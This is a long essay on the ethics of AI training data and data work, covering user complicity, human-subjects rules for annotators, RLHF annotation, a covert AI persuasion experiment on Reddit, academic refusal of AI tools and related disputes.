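In *Against Vibes Part 2* (March 2026), the computer scientist William Bowman argues that merely using a generative model isn't wrong, but strengthening the AI industry is. Bowman starts from the principle that people must not cause avoidable harm. In Bowman's view, the industry takes power from workers and uses it harmfully, so any action that gives it more power is wrong, such as repeating its claims uncritically or helping to spread its products into new areas of life.

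Bowman doubts that ordinary use has this effect. In Bowman's view, investment and debt sustain the industry, and most subscriptions seem to lose money, so the industry would stay as powerful as before even if everyone on earth boycotted it. That is hard to believe, since investors supply the money because they expect customers, and would presumably stop if every customer left.

In an addendum, Bowman calls it "a pretty compelling argument" that usage data may encourage further investment. This is a serious concession because Bowman refuses to weigh harms against benefits and counts even a small contribution to harm as unethical. By those principles, ordinary use is wrong if it strengthens the industry at all and the user has a harmless alternative. Someone who accepts weighing can say that the harm is real but often too small to matter much.

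Bowman's distinction still helps compare people's responsibility. A student who checks her grammar with a chatbot does much less for the industry than a dean who requires 40,000 students to use one. Bowman largely refuses to pay for these tools but uses some that are free to faculty, and has tried to restrict their use at the University of British Columbia.

### Blaming users and organising boycotts

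Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, object to focusing on users. They start with fans' anger at Taylor Swift over the alleged use of AI in a music video, and argue that such criticism distracts from the companies and governments that could prevent the harm. They say public debate has limited room, so talk of personal morality can crowd out demands for regulation. They base this partly on studies of how people discuss climate change.

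The objection is especially strong for data work. A developer can require its suppliers to pay a living wage, while a subscriber usually can't find out who the suppliers are. But this is mainly a reason not to shame users, and it doesn't settle whether they are complicit. A user can bear a small share of responsibility without reducing the developer's, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided. Personal concern also doesn't always displace political action. The students who campaigned against Russell presumably cared partly because their own universities' names were on the clothes. Maitra and colleagues also value individual and collective refusal, though they don't think we should expect it of individuals.

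Lawford-Smith argues that complicity does not automatically create a duty to boycott. If supply chains are obscure and there are few clean alternatives, avoiding complicity altogether may be impossible or too demanding. In that case, people should look for actions that reduce the injustice. They can also use a product less without giving it up. *Why not just boycott LLMs?* suggests this for a different reason, to slow the race between AI developers.

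Some academics have publicly called for people to refuse to use AI tools. For a single user worried about data workers, quietly cancelling a subscription is one of the less promising options. She could join others in demanding that the developer name its suppliers and set a minimum rate of pay, and say publicly that she will leave if it refuses. She could also give money to a workers' organisation such as the Data Labelers Association in Nairobi. Even $10 a year would probably help its members more than quietly cancelling a $20 subscription.

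## Duties of researchers who collect data or hire annotators

Researchers who scrape a forum or hire annotators deal directly with the people behind the training data, unlike chatbot subscribers. Universities have had rules for research on people since the 1970s, but AI research often falls outside them because the people involved are seldom patients or volunteers in an experiment.

### Who counts as a human subject

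In the United States, the main regulation is the Common Rule, which many federal agencies have adopted. It covers research that these agencies conduct or fund, and some universities apply it to all their research. It usually doesn't cover research that a company pays for itself. Where the rule applies, an ethics board must review research on human subjects unless the research is exempt.

The US health department's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) counts a living person as a human subject in two cases. In the first, a researcher obtains information by interacting with the person or intervening in their life, and then uses or analyses it. In the second, a researcher obtains, uses or generates private information that identifies the person. Information is private if it concerns behaviour that people could reasonably expect nobody was observing, or if they gave it for a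 specific purpose and could reasonably expect it not to be made public, as with a medical record.

A researcher who downloads ten million forum posts doesn't interact with the people who wrote them. If the posts count as public, they aren't private information either, so the people who wrote them are not human subjects and the ethics board has nothing to review.

A passport scan, like those in CommonPool, is harder to classify. It is probably private information, since its owner presumably never meant strangers to see it. But Merrimack College's *The Common Rule* lists an exemption for reusing identifiable private information that is "publicly available". A researcher could therefore argue that the scan is exempt because anyone can download it, even though that public access also puts its owner at risk.

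*Where are human subjects in Big Data research?* (Metcalf and Crawford, 2016) argues that the risk to people depends on what researchers do with data as well as how they got it. In one example, New York City released records of 173 million taxi rides with the drivers' licence numbers disguised. Analysts soon undid the disguise and could work out a driver's annual income. One showed how to guess which drivers were devout Muslims from who stopped at prayer times.

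In another of their cases, Facebook experimented on nearly 700,000 users by changing the emotional tone of the posts it showed them. An academic at Cornell University helped with the study, and according to the journal's editor, Cornell's review board approved his part because Facebook's dataset already existed. Facebook does not appear to have had an independent board review the experiment itself, and as a private company it didn't need to.

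When Metcalf and Crawford wrote, the government was proposing to remove most research on public datasets from review altogether. The final rule kept it in the exempt category, which usually means a quick check. Their objection still applies, because the exemption doesn't account for what someone could learn by combining several public datasets.

More review is not always better, however. Metcalf and Crawford describe a team that faced penalties for testing a checklist for inserting catheters without getting each patient's consent, although the study saved 1,500 lives in 18 months. Review also achieves little if boards ask the wrong questions. Researchers who used crime-mapping methods to try to identify the artist Banksy said an independent board had reviewed their study. They looked up the past addresses of a named man and his wife, and wrote that they respected his privacy because they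 used only public data. A short review of what the researchers hoped to infer, and about whom, would have been more useful than a check on whether the records were public.

### Subjects or staff?

Paid annotation escapes review for a different reason. The researcher interacts with the workers, but the information they provide may not be about them. In *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022) think that whether the workers are human subjects depends on whether the researcher analyses information about them or merely information from them.

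In one study they discuss, crowdworkers each wrote seven truths and seven plausible lies, and the researchers analysed how deception related to the writers' age and gender. Those workers were human subjects. In another, crowdworkers marked the parts of speech in sentences so that a model could learn grammar. The labels came from the workers but were about the sentences, so Kaushik and colleagues count these workers as extra members of the research team. Their argument runs:

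1. How we classify an activity should depend on what the activity is, not on who does it.
2. Researchers often label data themselves, and they are not then subjects of their own studies.
3. Therefore, crowdworkers who do the same labelling are not subjects either.

They add that if everyone who supplied information for a study were a subject, so would be every laboratory assistant.

The argument is convincing about how to classify crowdworkers, but much less reassuring about how they would be protected. A researcher who labels abusive text can stop for the day without losing pay, but a crowdworker can't. Kaushik and colleagues accept that such workers can come to harm and say that employment rules should protect them, but those rules often don't cover crowdworkers, most of whom are self-employed. A worker whom the ethics board treats as staff and the law treats as a contractor may be protected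 by neither research ethics rules nor employment law. Universities could fix this by giving annotators the same minimum pay and safety rules as their own research assistants.

Kaushik and colleagues also found a loophole that may let two teams avoid the ethics review a single team would need for the same work. The first team collects crowdworkers' answers, trains a model on them and publishes the dataset with anonymous worker numbers. The second team uses those numbers to study the workers, as one group did when it trained a model to predict which worker had written a given text. The first team may not need review because it never analyses the workers, and the second may not need it because it never interacts with them and doesn't have their names.

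They would close this gap by making the Common Rule cover researchers who release such information as well as those who analyse it. That would not stop one team from splitting a project into two applications, so they also want boards to consider related studies together. Joint review is sensible but difficult, because AI researchers often think of a question only after they have the data.

### Following rules or giving an opinion

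The distinction between information about workers and information from them is hardest to apply to RLHF, in which raters choose the better of two chatbot replies. A rater's choice might show which reply is better, or only which one the rater prefers. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers have been unclear about which of these they want.

Under Coyne's extension model, annotators apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper says the researchers were aligning the system to their own preferences and describes favouring applicants who agreed with them. Under the evidence model, annotators tell the designers something new, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Coyne places Anthropic's early work here because Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Under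 the authority model, a representative group of annotators has some right to decide how the system behaves, roughly like a jury.

Combined with the test Kaushik and colleagues propose, these models suggest different duties:

| What the annotator provides | Example question | Closest comparison | Can the researcher reject her work for disagreeing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer's view | Which reply best fits company policy? | Research assistant | Yes, if the instructions were clear |
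| Evidence about a fact | Is this dose of medicine correct? | Expert consultant | Only if she was careless |
| Evidence about opinions | Do you find this joke offensive? | Survey respondent | No |
| A decision | Should the chatbot refuse this request? | Juror | No |

All annotators give up time and effort, whether they apply a designer's rules or provide their own opinions as data. Those who provide opinions also reveal something about themselves, such as their politics or what they find insulting, so researchers should ask for their informed consent and keep their answers confidential. It would also be unfair for a researcher to ask for an annotator's honest opinion and then refuse to pay for an unusual answer.

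In other respects, researchers owe the two annotators the same, because a graphic description of abuse can disturb either of them and both need the money. The difference in what they reveal is a reason to give the second annotator extra protection, but not to give the first one less.

Vague instructions make it hard to treat annotators fairly. OpenAI told its contractors to ensure that replies were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". As Coyne points out, an annotator could take this to mean by the company's standards, her community's or her own. If the company then drops people who disagree with it, she may lose work because she misunderstood unclear instructions.

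Coyne also warns of something close to "responsibility laundering". A developer might claim that representative raters decided what its chatbot may say, while quietly choosing raters who agree with the company. The raters would then seem to share the blame for harmful answers, even though the developer kept control.

### What a NeurIPS paper must report

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, requires authors to attach a checklist to their papers. They answer each question "yes", "no" or "NA" (not applicable) and briefly justify the answer. One question is whether the paper includes the full instructions given to crowdworkers or human subjects and details of their pay. Another covers risks to participants and approval by an ethics board. A "no" does not by itself lead to rejection.

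Under the guidance on pay, workers should receive at least the minimum wage "in the country of the data collector". If the collector is the researcher, an American team must pay a worker in Nairobi at least $7.25 an hour, nearly five times the $1.52 minimum for a receptionist there. A team in Switzerland would have no floor, because the country has no national minimum wage. The conference's code of ethics refers instead to the minimum rate in the region where the work is carried out, which could permit the $1.52 rate in Nairobi. To be safe, a researcher can pay whichever minimum is higher.

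Complying also requires knowing how long the work takes. In one experiment that Kaushik and colleagues describe, crowdworkers earned 15 cents for each question they wrote and wrote five questions per passage. A worker would have to read the passage and write all five in about six minutes to earn $7.25 an hour before any bonus. Readers can't tell whether workers earned that much if a paper reports only the rate per question.

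Older papers often reported even less. Boaz Shmueli and colleagues examined papers from three leading language-technology conferences between 2015 and 2020 and found 703 that used crowdworkers. Only 14 (2%) mentioned an ethics board's approval or exemption, and most did not report the workers' pay. Some studies may have had approval that the papers didn't mention, and by the reasoning above many did not need it. The survey predates the current checklist, so it can't show whether the checklist has helped.

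Even a correctly completed checklist leaves out a great deal of labour. Suppose a team tests whether a commercial chatbot can solve physics problems and hires nobody. The team would correctly answer "NA", which the guidance defines as meaning that a paper involves neither crowdsourcing nor human subjects, even though the chatbot may depend on thousands of paid ratings. Another question covers crediting the makers of existing models and datasets and respecting their licences, but none covers who labelled the data behind a model or what they earned.

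The authors usually couldn't find out the figures, so requiring them would be unreasonable. The conference could still ask authors to state what the developer has disclosed about its data workers. Many papers would include the same sentence saying that the developer had disclosed nothing, but readers would no longer take "NA" to mean that nobody had done the work.

### Paying people to recall discrimination

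In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) tested whether annotators judge possible hate speech differently after thinking about their own lives. They recruited 104 people in Canada and the United States. Sixty read about a public dispute, such as one over housing for migrants, and discussed it with a chatbot that asked about their experiences. A model turned each conversation into a short first-person story, which the participant could reread while labelling ten ambiguous posts. The other 44 labelled posts without the conversation or the story.

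Those who had the conversation rated the posts as more harmful on average, at 3.12 on a five-point scale compared with 2.78. They also disagreed more, which suggests that the conversation brought out real differences between them instead of steering everyone to the same answer. The posts were synthetic and deliberately ambiguous, so the effect would probably be smaller on ordinary posts.

Munir and colleagues paid participants CAD 15 to 20 an hour, obtained their informed consent and had an ethics board's approval. The pay is good for crowdwork, but the minimum wage in Ontario, where the researchers work, has been above CAD 17 since October 2024. Several participants described discrimination, hostility to their religion or insecure immigration status. The researchers describe this emotional labour as a burden on workers, and they limited it by ending the conversation after five turns.

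A higher wage would not make those memories less painful, and the main results concern labels and time, not how participants felt afterwards. The design also shows how easily research aims can conflict with care for participants. If a reply was shorter than 12 words, the chatbot was supposed to ask for a concrete memory. Munir and colleagues say it did not press people who gave thin answers on sensitive subjects, but software can't easily distinguish a lazy answer from a reluctant one. A button to skip a question without losing pay would be safer.

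### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who, unlike the participants in that study, did not know they were taking part. They ran the experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members, where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind.

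*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how the researchers ran 34 accounts without disclosing that AI wrote the comments. Some comments responded only to the post. Others were also tailored to the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the user's past posts. A third kind came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 replies, a model chose the best, and the account posted it after a random delay. The instructions for guessing users' traits falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

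Some accounts used invented personas. The examples in 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* include a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed later analysed the 1,532 comments that Reddit allowed the moderators to release. They found that 43% claimed a personal identity or experience and 46% referred to an identity of the other user or of some group. The 46% includes remarks about groups such as teenagers or American tourists, so it doesn't show how often the profiling affected a comment.

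The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The researchers said that a person had checked every comment for harmful content before posting it. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking it. They also said that asking for consent would have made the experiment unrealistic.

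Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that the moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation". They asked the university to apologise and to keep the results unpublished. They complained that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the ethics board. The moderators were open to research in general and had helped more than a dozen academic teams. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using an offline archive of the forum (Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*).

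The university at first stood by its approval but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The board had advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. Reddit banned the accounts and considered suing. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university then said the results would not be published and that it was investigating.

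Under the Common Rule, the forum's users would have been human subjects, since the researchers interacted with them and analysed their responses. The exemption for harmless behavioural experiments does not apply when researchers deceive people who haven't agreed in advance to be deceived. A board can waive consent if the risk is minimal and the study would be impracticable without the waiver. A user who confides in a supposed fellow survivor of sexual assault faces a more serious risk than losing an argument, even if, as the researchers could have argued, people visit this forum to debate strangers and most comments were harmless.

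The draft paper reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones (PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*). The false identities make the study less ethical and also weaken that finding. A comment from an invented trauma counsellor may win a delta because of the argument or because of the lie, and the result doesn't separate the two.

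Other researchers have studied the same subject with consent. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants agreed to take part but did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes another experiment with consent, in which researchers told participants afterwards who had been trying to persuade them. Researchers can therefore conceal a good deal from people who have agreed to be in a study.

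These experiments can't show how AI persuades people who are not expecting an experiment, which was the Zurich team's best reason for secrecy. A less harmful study might have come close to showing this. The team could have asked the moderators to announce that some accounts would be AI for the next few months. It could also have let members opt out, and banned profiling and invented biographies. The announcement would have made members more suspicious and the results harder to interpret. If the moderators had still refused, the team should have accepted that it could not do the study there.

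### Studying data workers without exploiting them

Researchers who investigate exploitation can repeat parts of it. An academic might interview moderators about their trauma without paying them, publish a well-received article and get promoted, while the moderators remain unemployed. In 2009, the education scholar Eve Tuck made a related criticism of "damage-centered" research, which documents a community's suffering in the hope that someone will respond. She argued that even well-meant research of this kind can teach people to see themselves as broken, and that the promised help may never come.

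Paying participants is the easiest improvement. Twenty 90-minute interviews at $25 an hour cost $750, which is less than many academics spend on one conference trip. A large payment could tempt a worker to take risks, such as breaking a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can reduce that problem by paying the full amount even if the worker skips questions or stops early.

Removing names is often not enough to protect workers. An employer may recognise someone from her native language, her team and the month she left. Researchers can let participants check their quotations, and withdraw them, before publication. Researchers should also explain the legal risks of discussing confidential work, because a worker who signed an agreement years ago may not have a copy. They can answer some questions from documents or published job advertisements without putting anyone at risk.

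Researchers also need to consider how much they ask of the same people. A few former moderators in Nairobi have spoken to many journalists and academics, and each new interview may make them recall the same images. Someone starting a project should read the existing testimony first and ask only for what is missing.

Workers may have better ideas than researchers about what to study. In 2014, Mechanical Turk workers wrote guidelines asking academics who hire them to say who they are, estimate task times honestly and avoid unfair rejections. Projects such as the Data Workers' Inquiry go further by making workers researchers or co-authors. Co-authorship gives workers credit, but it can also expose them to blacklisting, so they should be able to choose a pseudonym. It also takes time, and workers without an academic salary do that work for free unless the project pays them.

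## Researchers who use AI tools

Researchers who use finished AI tools are customers. They don't scrape the training data or hire the data workers, but their profession expects them to meet standards of integrity that most customers can ignore. Some academics argue that researchers can't meet those standards while using the generative AI products now on sale.

### The case for refusal

In June 2025, Guest, van Rooij and colleagues' *Open Letter* asked the boards of Dutch universities to keep AI out of university software, ban it from student assignments and reconsider financial ties with AI companies. Three months later, 18 academics, most of them working in the Netherlands, made the case at length in a position paper, Guest, Suarez and colleagues' *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia* (journal version 2026).

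The paper judges AI products by five principles of research integrity: honesty, scrupulousness, transparency, independence and responsibility. Scrupulous researchers, for instance, use only products that someone has validated for the scientific task at hand. The principle of responsibility says that researchers' use of AI must not harm people, animals or the environment, or break rules on copyright, privacy and labour. The argument about data and labour depends on this principle:

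1. Researchers must not use a product if doing so harms people or breaks rules on copyright, privacy or labour.
2. Developers harm creators and data workers, and break such rules, in making commercial AI products.
3. Researchers who use the products share responsibility for those harms and violations.
4. Therefore, researchers must not use commercial AI products.

Guest and colleagues also argue that the tools weaken students' ability to write and think, and that companies exaggerate what the tools can do. These claims are independent of the argument about data and labour. They could be true even of a chatbot trained by well-paid staff on licensed text.

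The open letter is mostly about education and hype. It accuses AI of stealing from scholarship and warns universities against giving away their data for training. It doesn't mention data workers, although its reading list includes Perrigo's investigation of Sama.

The third premise needs the most support. The principle of responsibility concerns what researchers do with AI, whereas scraping and labelling mostly happen before they use it. To connect researchers to that earlier work, critics need one of the accounts of complicity discussed earlier, and these suggest that an individual user's share of responsibility is small. The second premise is also too broad, since courts still disagree about whether training infringes copyright. The argument therefore gives researchers a reason to avoid commercial AI, but doesn't show that they must never use it.

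Another complaint is that academics themselves did not consent. Leiden University (2026), announcing a seminar on the subject, describes software updates that arrive bundled with chatbots, and says that academics, students and support staff had no say. The complaint is fair, and it also reduces these people's responsibility, because someone who can't remove a chatbot from the word processor her employer requires has hardly chosen to support its maker.

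Guest and colleagues compare quitting AI to quitting smoking. The blog post *“Uncritical AI Adoption” vs. the Gain Equation* objects that a university can keep cigarettes out of a classroom but not AI, which is already part of Word and Google. The comparison also fits the argument about deskilling better than the argument about labour. Smokers mainly harm themselves and people nearby, so buying a shirt made in a sweatshop is a closer comparison for the argument about labour.

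### The qualitative researchers' letter

Qualitative researchers study material such as interviews and field notes. In reflexive thematic analysis, a common method, they look for patterns of meaning and treat their own background and viewpoint as part of the analysis rather than as a bias to remove. In Jowsey, Braun and colleagues' *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (2025), 419 researchers from 32 countries reject generative AI for this kind of work.

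Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)*, summarises the three reasons Jowsey et al. give: AI can't make meaning, humans should do qualitative research, and AI does too much harm to the environment and to the workers who filter out toxic content. In their letter, Jowsey et al. call the third reason ethical rather than methodological, but describe the three as "interconnected".

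If a tool is useless for a task, researchers have no good reason to accept even a small share in a wrong by using it. This objection is weaker for simpler work, such as counting how many interviewees mention debt, where the researcher's viewpoint matters less. Couto Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods*, would not make this exception, since they consider generative AI methodologically invalid for qualitative research in general.

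### Replies that leave out labour

Most replies defend the usefulness of the tools. *Against the “Against”*, a post on the Replicability Index blog written with ChatGPT's help, accuses Guest and colleagues of treating all use as uncritical. It describes students using AI to check statistical assumptions, test competing ideas and get through difficult texts. Its author, who is not a native English speaker, also uses AI to polish prose so that reviewers judge the science instead of the fluency. These are good answers to the claim that AI always makes people less skilled, but the post doesn't address the objections about consent to the use of training data or about data workers.

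Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, does mention the workers. Goh runs AILYZE, which sells AI for qualitative research, and describes a study in which AI helped to analyse 371 transcripts of schoolchildren's discussions and agreed with expert analysts 96% of the time. In one disagreement, the AI counted a child's personal anecdote as evidence for an argument, and the researchers decided they had been wrong to dismiss it. By the study's estimate, the work would have taken two research assistants most of an academic year without AI.

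Agreement with experts is a poor test of reflexive analysis, because two researchers aren't expected to find the same themes. The anecdote is better evidence because it shows how AI can make people question their own assumptions. Goh says the labour objection "deserves serious attention", then argues that the letter doesn't ultimately depend on it. Even if Goh is right about the letter, the objection still needs an answer.

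In *Beyond Binary Positions*, Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) call for critical engagement and ethical responsibility instead of complete rejection. *Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research?* points out that "generative AI" covers many kinds of model, including open ones that scholars can run and adjust on their own computers. Running a downloaded model needn't fund further scraping or labelling, and it lets researchers keep their interviews private.

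### Choosing suppliers by their labour record

Some researchers at Fairwork take a position between refusing AI tools and using them as usual. They urge universities to examine the labour behind AI and to prefer suppliers with higher Fairwork scores. This would give companies a reason to improve, which quietly abstaining usually doesn't.

The first difficulty is the poor choice of data-labelling platforms. According to Du and Okolo, Fairwork surveyed more than 700 workers and found that none of the 15 platforms it assessed did better than the "bare minimum". The scores are also hard to use because they rate the companies that supply labels, while a university buys a chatbot from a developer that may not say which suppliers it used.

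Universities could reward disclosure and fair pay when they invite bids for AI tools. Suppose a university awards 100 points for price, quality and security, and adds 10 for disclosing suppliers and meeting a minimum standard of pay. A developer that discloses nothing gets none of the 10 points. If no developer discloses anything, the rule doesn't affect the result, but the first to publish a good record gains an advantage over the rest.

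### What research guidance says

The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) are non-binding advice for researchers, universities and funding bodies. They tell researchers to take responsibility for what they publish, disclose substantial use of AI, check its output, protect confidential material and avoid relying on AI in peer review. They don't mention data workers.

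The guidelines treat training data mainly as a source of bias. They say the underlying models are trained on "extensive amounts of unlabelled data", which is accurate for pre-training but leaves out the people who later write and rate answers. On intellectual property, they mostly warn researchers against uploading protected work or plagiarising through AI. They come closest to addressing how a product was made when they advise funding bodies to consider respect for intellectual property when choosing tools.

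The guidelines cover indirect harm, including harm to the environment. Under the guidelines, researchers should consider whether an AI tool suits the task and try to limit its environmental impact, and universities should keep track of that impact. Similar guidance could apply to labour. The principle of respect covers society, fairness and the prevention of harm, but the guidelines contain no practical advice for a researcher worried about moderators in Nairobi.

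The next update may not add any. STM, the academic publishers' association, says in its notice *EU COM group on generative AI use in science* that new working groups will consider the use of AI in proposal evaluation and peer review, as well as the declaration of AI use.

In *Resisting Enchantment and Determinism*, Guersenzvaig and Monett (2026) criticise what they call "responsible realism", in which institutions admit AI's harms, promote it anyway and leave individual users to reduce the harm. Their criticism is a reason not to add a labour rule that applies only to individual researchers. A researcher can check whether a citation exists but can't find out who labelled the data. The university that negotiates the contract can at least ask.

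Academics who hire workers directly have more guidance. In *Ethics of Data Work*, Yang, Strippel and colleagues propose principles for them, based on two focus groups and two expert workshops in 2024. The group included data workers. But a researcher who buys access to a chatbot doesn't hire anyone, so these principles don't apply.

### Why some academics avoid AI

Surveys suggest that many researchers worry about what AI produces. In a 2023 survey of more than 1,600 scientists by the journal *Nature*, about two-thirds were concerned about misinformation, and similar shares were concerned about plagiarism and about mistakes in research papers. In 2024, Zhehui Liao and colleagues surveyed 816 published researchers and found that 81% had already used language models in their work. Women, non-binary people and senior researchers reported more ethical concerns.

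None of these figures measures how many people avoid AI because of its data or labour. The 419 signatures don't either, since someone might sign the letter for only one of its three reasons.

### Replacing annotators and participants

Models can now do much of the annotation that researchers used to hire people for. In 2023 Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues compared ChatGPT with Mechanical Turk workers at labelling tweets and news articles. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average and cost less than $0.003 per label, about a thirtieth as much as the workers.

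As with cancelled subscriptions, losing labelling work can help people if the work was making them ill, as labelling videos of murder might, but otherwise it mostly costs them income. An employer can protect workers from harmful labelling by moving them to safer work at the same pay. Sama's workers didn't get this when the OpenAI project ended.

Partial automation can also make the remaining work worse. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 posts are violent, and a model clears 900 harmless posts and sends the other 100 to moderators. A moderator who used to see one violent post in 20 now sees one in two. If her employer doesn't reduce her quota, she will see ten times as many violent posts in a shift.

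The model's skill rests partly on the work of earlier annotators, whom developers paid once. That isn't wrong in itself, since a builder gets no fee each time someone crosses her bridge. The annotators have a stronger complaint if their pay was unfair from the start, or if the developers hid that they were training a replacement.

Some researchers also want models to stand in for participants. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) cites a 2024 proposal to use AI bots as simulated subjects in engineering education research. Simulation would let a researcher try out questions about torture without asking survivors to relive it. But a simulated survivor's answers come from what other people have written. Angelina Wang and colleagues (2025) compared four models with 3,200 people and found that the models misrepresented social groups and understated the differences within them. If a ministry based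 its policy on simulated refugees, real refugees would lose a chance to be heard. Simulation is therefore better suited to testing a questionnaire than to replacing its respondents.

### Scholars' work as a source of data

Academics also supply training data. In May 2024 Informa, which owns the publisher Taylor & Francis, announced a deal giving Microsoft access to its content for an initial $10 million. Informa later expected more than $75 million from AI deals that year, and another publisher, Wiley, expected $44 million. Some Taylor & Francis authors were upset that nobody had told them. Cambridge University Press instead asked its authors to opt in.

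Many academics sign over the copyright in their articles, so these deals can be legal, like the picture agency's sale of the illustrator's drawings. Unlike illustrators, academics usually have a salary and don't expect payment for articles. The public may have the stronger complaint, because a university can use public money to pay for research, then for a journal subscription to read it, and then for a chatbot trained on it.

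Deng and Liu (2026), in *The Relic Condition*, tested how far a scholar's publications could be used to replace her. They extracted the characteristic concepts, standards and arguments from the published work of two prominent scholars of cultural heritage (about 1,742 pages for one of them) and turned these into instructions for a general language model. The resulting "scholar-bots" reviewed papers, supervised doctoral students, wrote lectures and debated each other.

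Three senior academics assessed the work, and in every overall assessment they placed both bots at least at the level of Senior Lecturer in Australia, roughly a tenured associate professor in the United States. They had more reservations about the lectures than about the reviews and supervision, partly because the lectures lacked a question-and-answer session. Ten research students rated the bots 6.7 out of 7 on average.

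The students came from one author's academic network. Two scholars in one field are also too few to show how many others a bot could imitate. The bots had different strengths, which resembled those of the scholars they were based on. This suggests that the method captured something individual about each scholar, but the scores don't show how much of the bots' quality came from the publications and how much from the underlying model.

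The study also exposes a gap in proposals to control training. Deng and Liu gave instructions to an existing model rather than training one on the scholars' work. A right to forbid training would not clearly cover this, so they call for rules on disclosure, consent, compensation and deployment. Nobody thinks students need permission to learn to reason like their supervisors. But when a bot is sold under a scholar's name, readers may take its opinions for hers. The Kantian complaint about making an author speak against her will was weak for pictures in an artist's style, but it is much stronger here.

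### The CRISPR dispute

Unpublished research raises a further problem. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted to edit genes. The new system's function was still unknown in early October.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested (Hunt, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). Anthropic replied that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that the company's biology team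 can't read them (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

If both statements are true, the Copenhagen chats did not reach the agents through training or through the biology team. However, Anthropic may train on chats from users who opt in, according to its training notice, so the first statement may not cover every user. Two groups searching similar data can also find the same thing independently, as has often happened in science. An outside auditor could compare the team's chats with Anthropic's instructions to its agents and check which data went into the model.

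Researchers have reason to be careful even if nobody copied anything. A company that sells them a research tool may also compete with them and could learn their plans through the tool, as Google feared Meta could through Scale AI. In its guidelines, the Commission advises researchers not to upload unpublished work to an outside system without assurances about how the work will be reused. Researchers have less reason to trust such an assurance when it comes from a competitor and they can't check it.

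### What abstaining costs

In some fields, researchers no longer have a good reason to avoid AI tools on the grounds that AI can't produce "actual, qualitative academic work", a claim included in a 2025 Radboud University article on the Guest paper. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes Claude's designs for small proteins that latch tightly onto a target, as many drugs do. Engineers have historically needed months per target to design them. Some of Claude's strongest designs bound several times more tightly than the best published result, and two outside firms made and tested the proteins.

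Patients might wait longer for treatments if a whole field refused to use AI tools. But if only one laboratory refuses, another will probably make the discovery a little later, and most of the harm will be to the careers of the people who abstained. Defenders of AI who say that one user's refusal does almost nothing for data workers should therefore admit that it may also do little harm to science.

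How much researchers lose by avoiding AI also depends on the task. A biologist may lose months by giving it up for protein design, but only an afternoon by writing her own abstracts. Trotta (2025), in *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia*, considers AI indispensable for data analysis but still urges restraint, so that academia continues to advance knowledge for humans. Most of the criticisms in this debate also don't apply to some scientific AI, such as a program that learns to classify galaxies from telescope images and isn't trained on novelists' work or anyone's medical history.

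### Ten thousand interview excerpts

Suppose a sociologist has interviewed 400 people about living in debt and divided the transcripts into 10,000 excerpts. She wants to code each excerpt by marking which of 12 themes it contains, such as shame or help from relatives. A trained person takes 90 seconds per excerpt, so the job takes 250 hours.

Student assistants at $20 an hour would cost $5,000. Crowdworkers at $15 an hour would cost $9,000 if two people coded each excerpt and the platform added a 20% fee. A commercial model might cost $75, plus $500 for students to code 1,000 excerpts as a check. An open model on a university computer would need the same $500 check and some time to set up.

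| Charge | Student assistants | Crowdworkers | Commercial model | Local open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing consent | Low risk if interviewees agreed to a research team | Strangers read the interviews | Interviews go to a company, and the model probably learned from scraped personal data | Interviews stay at the university, but the same doubt about training data |
| Theft | None | None | Disputed | Disputed, unless all the training text was openly licensed |
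| Extraction | Interviewees may get little back | The same, and the platform takes a fee | The same, and the developer gains a customer | The same, but the developer gets no payment |
| Hidden labour | Easy to avoid by naming the assistants | Workers are anonymous, but she can report their pay | She may be unable to learn who labelled the data | Often the same |
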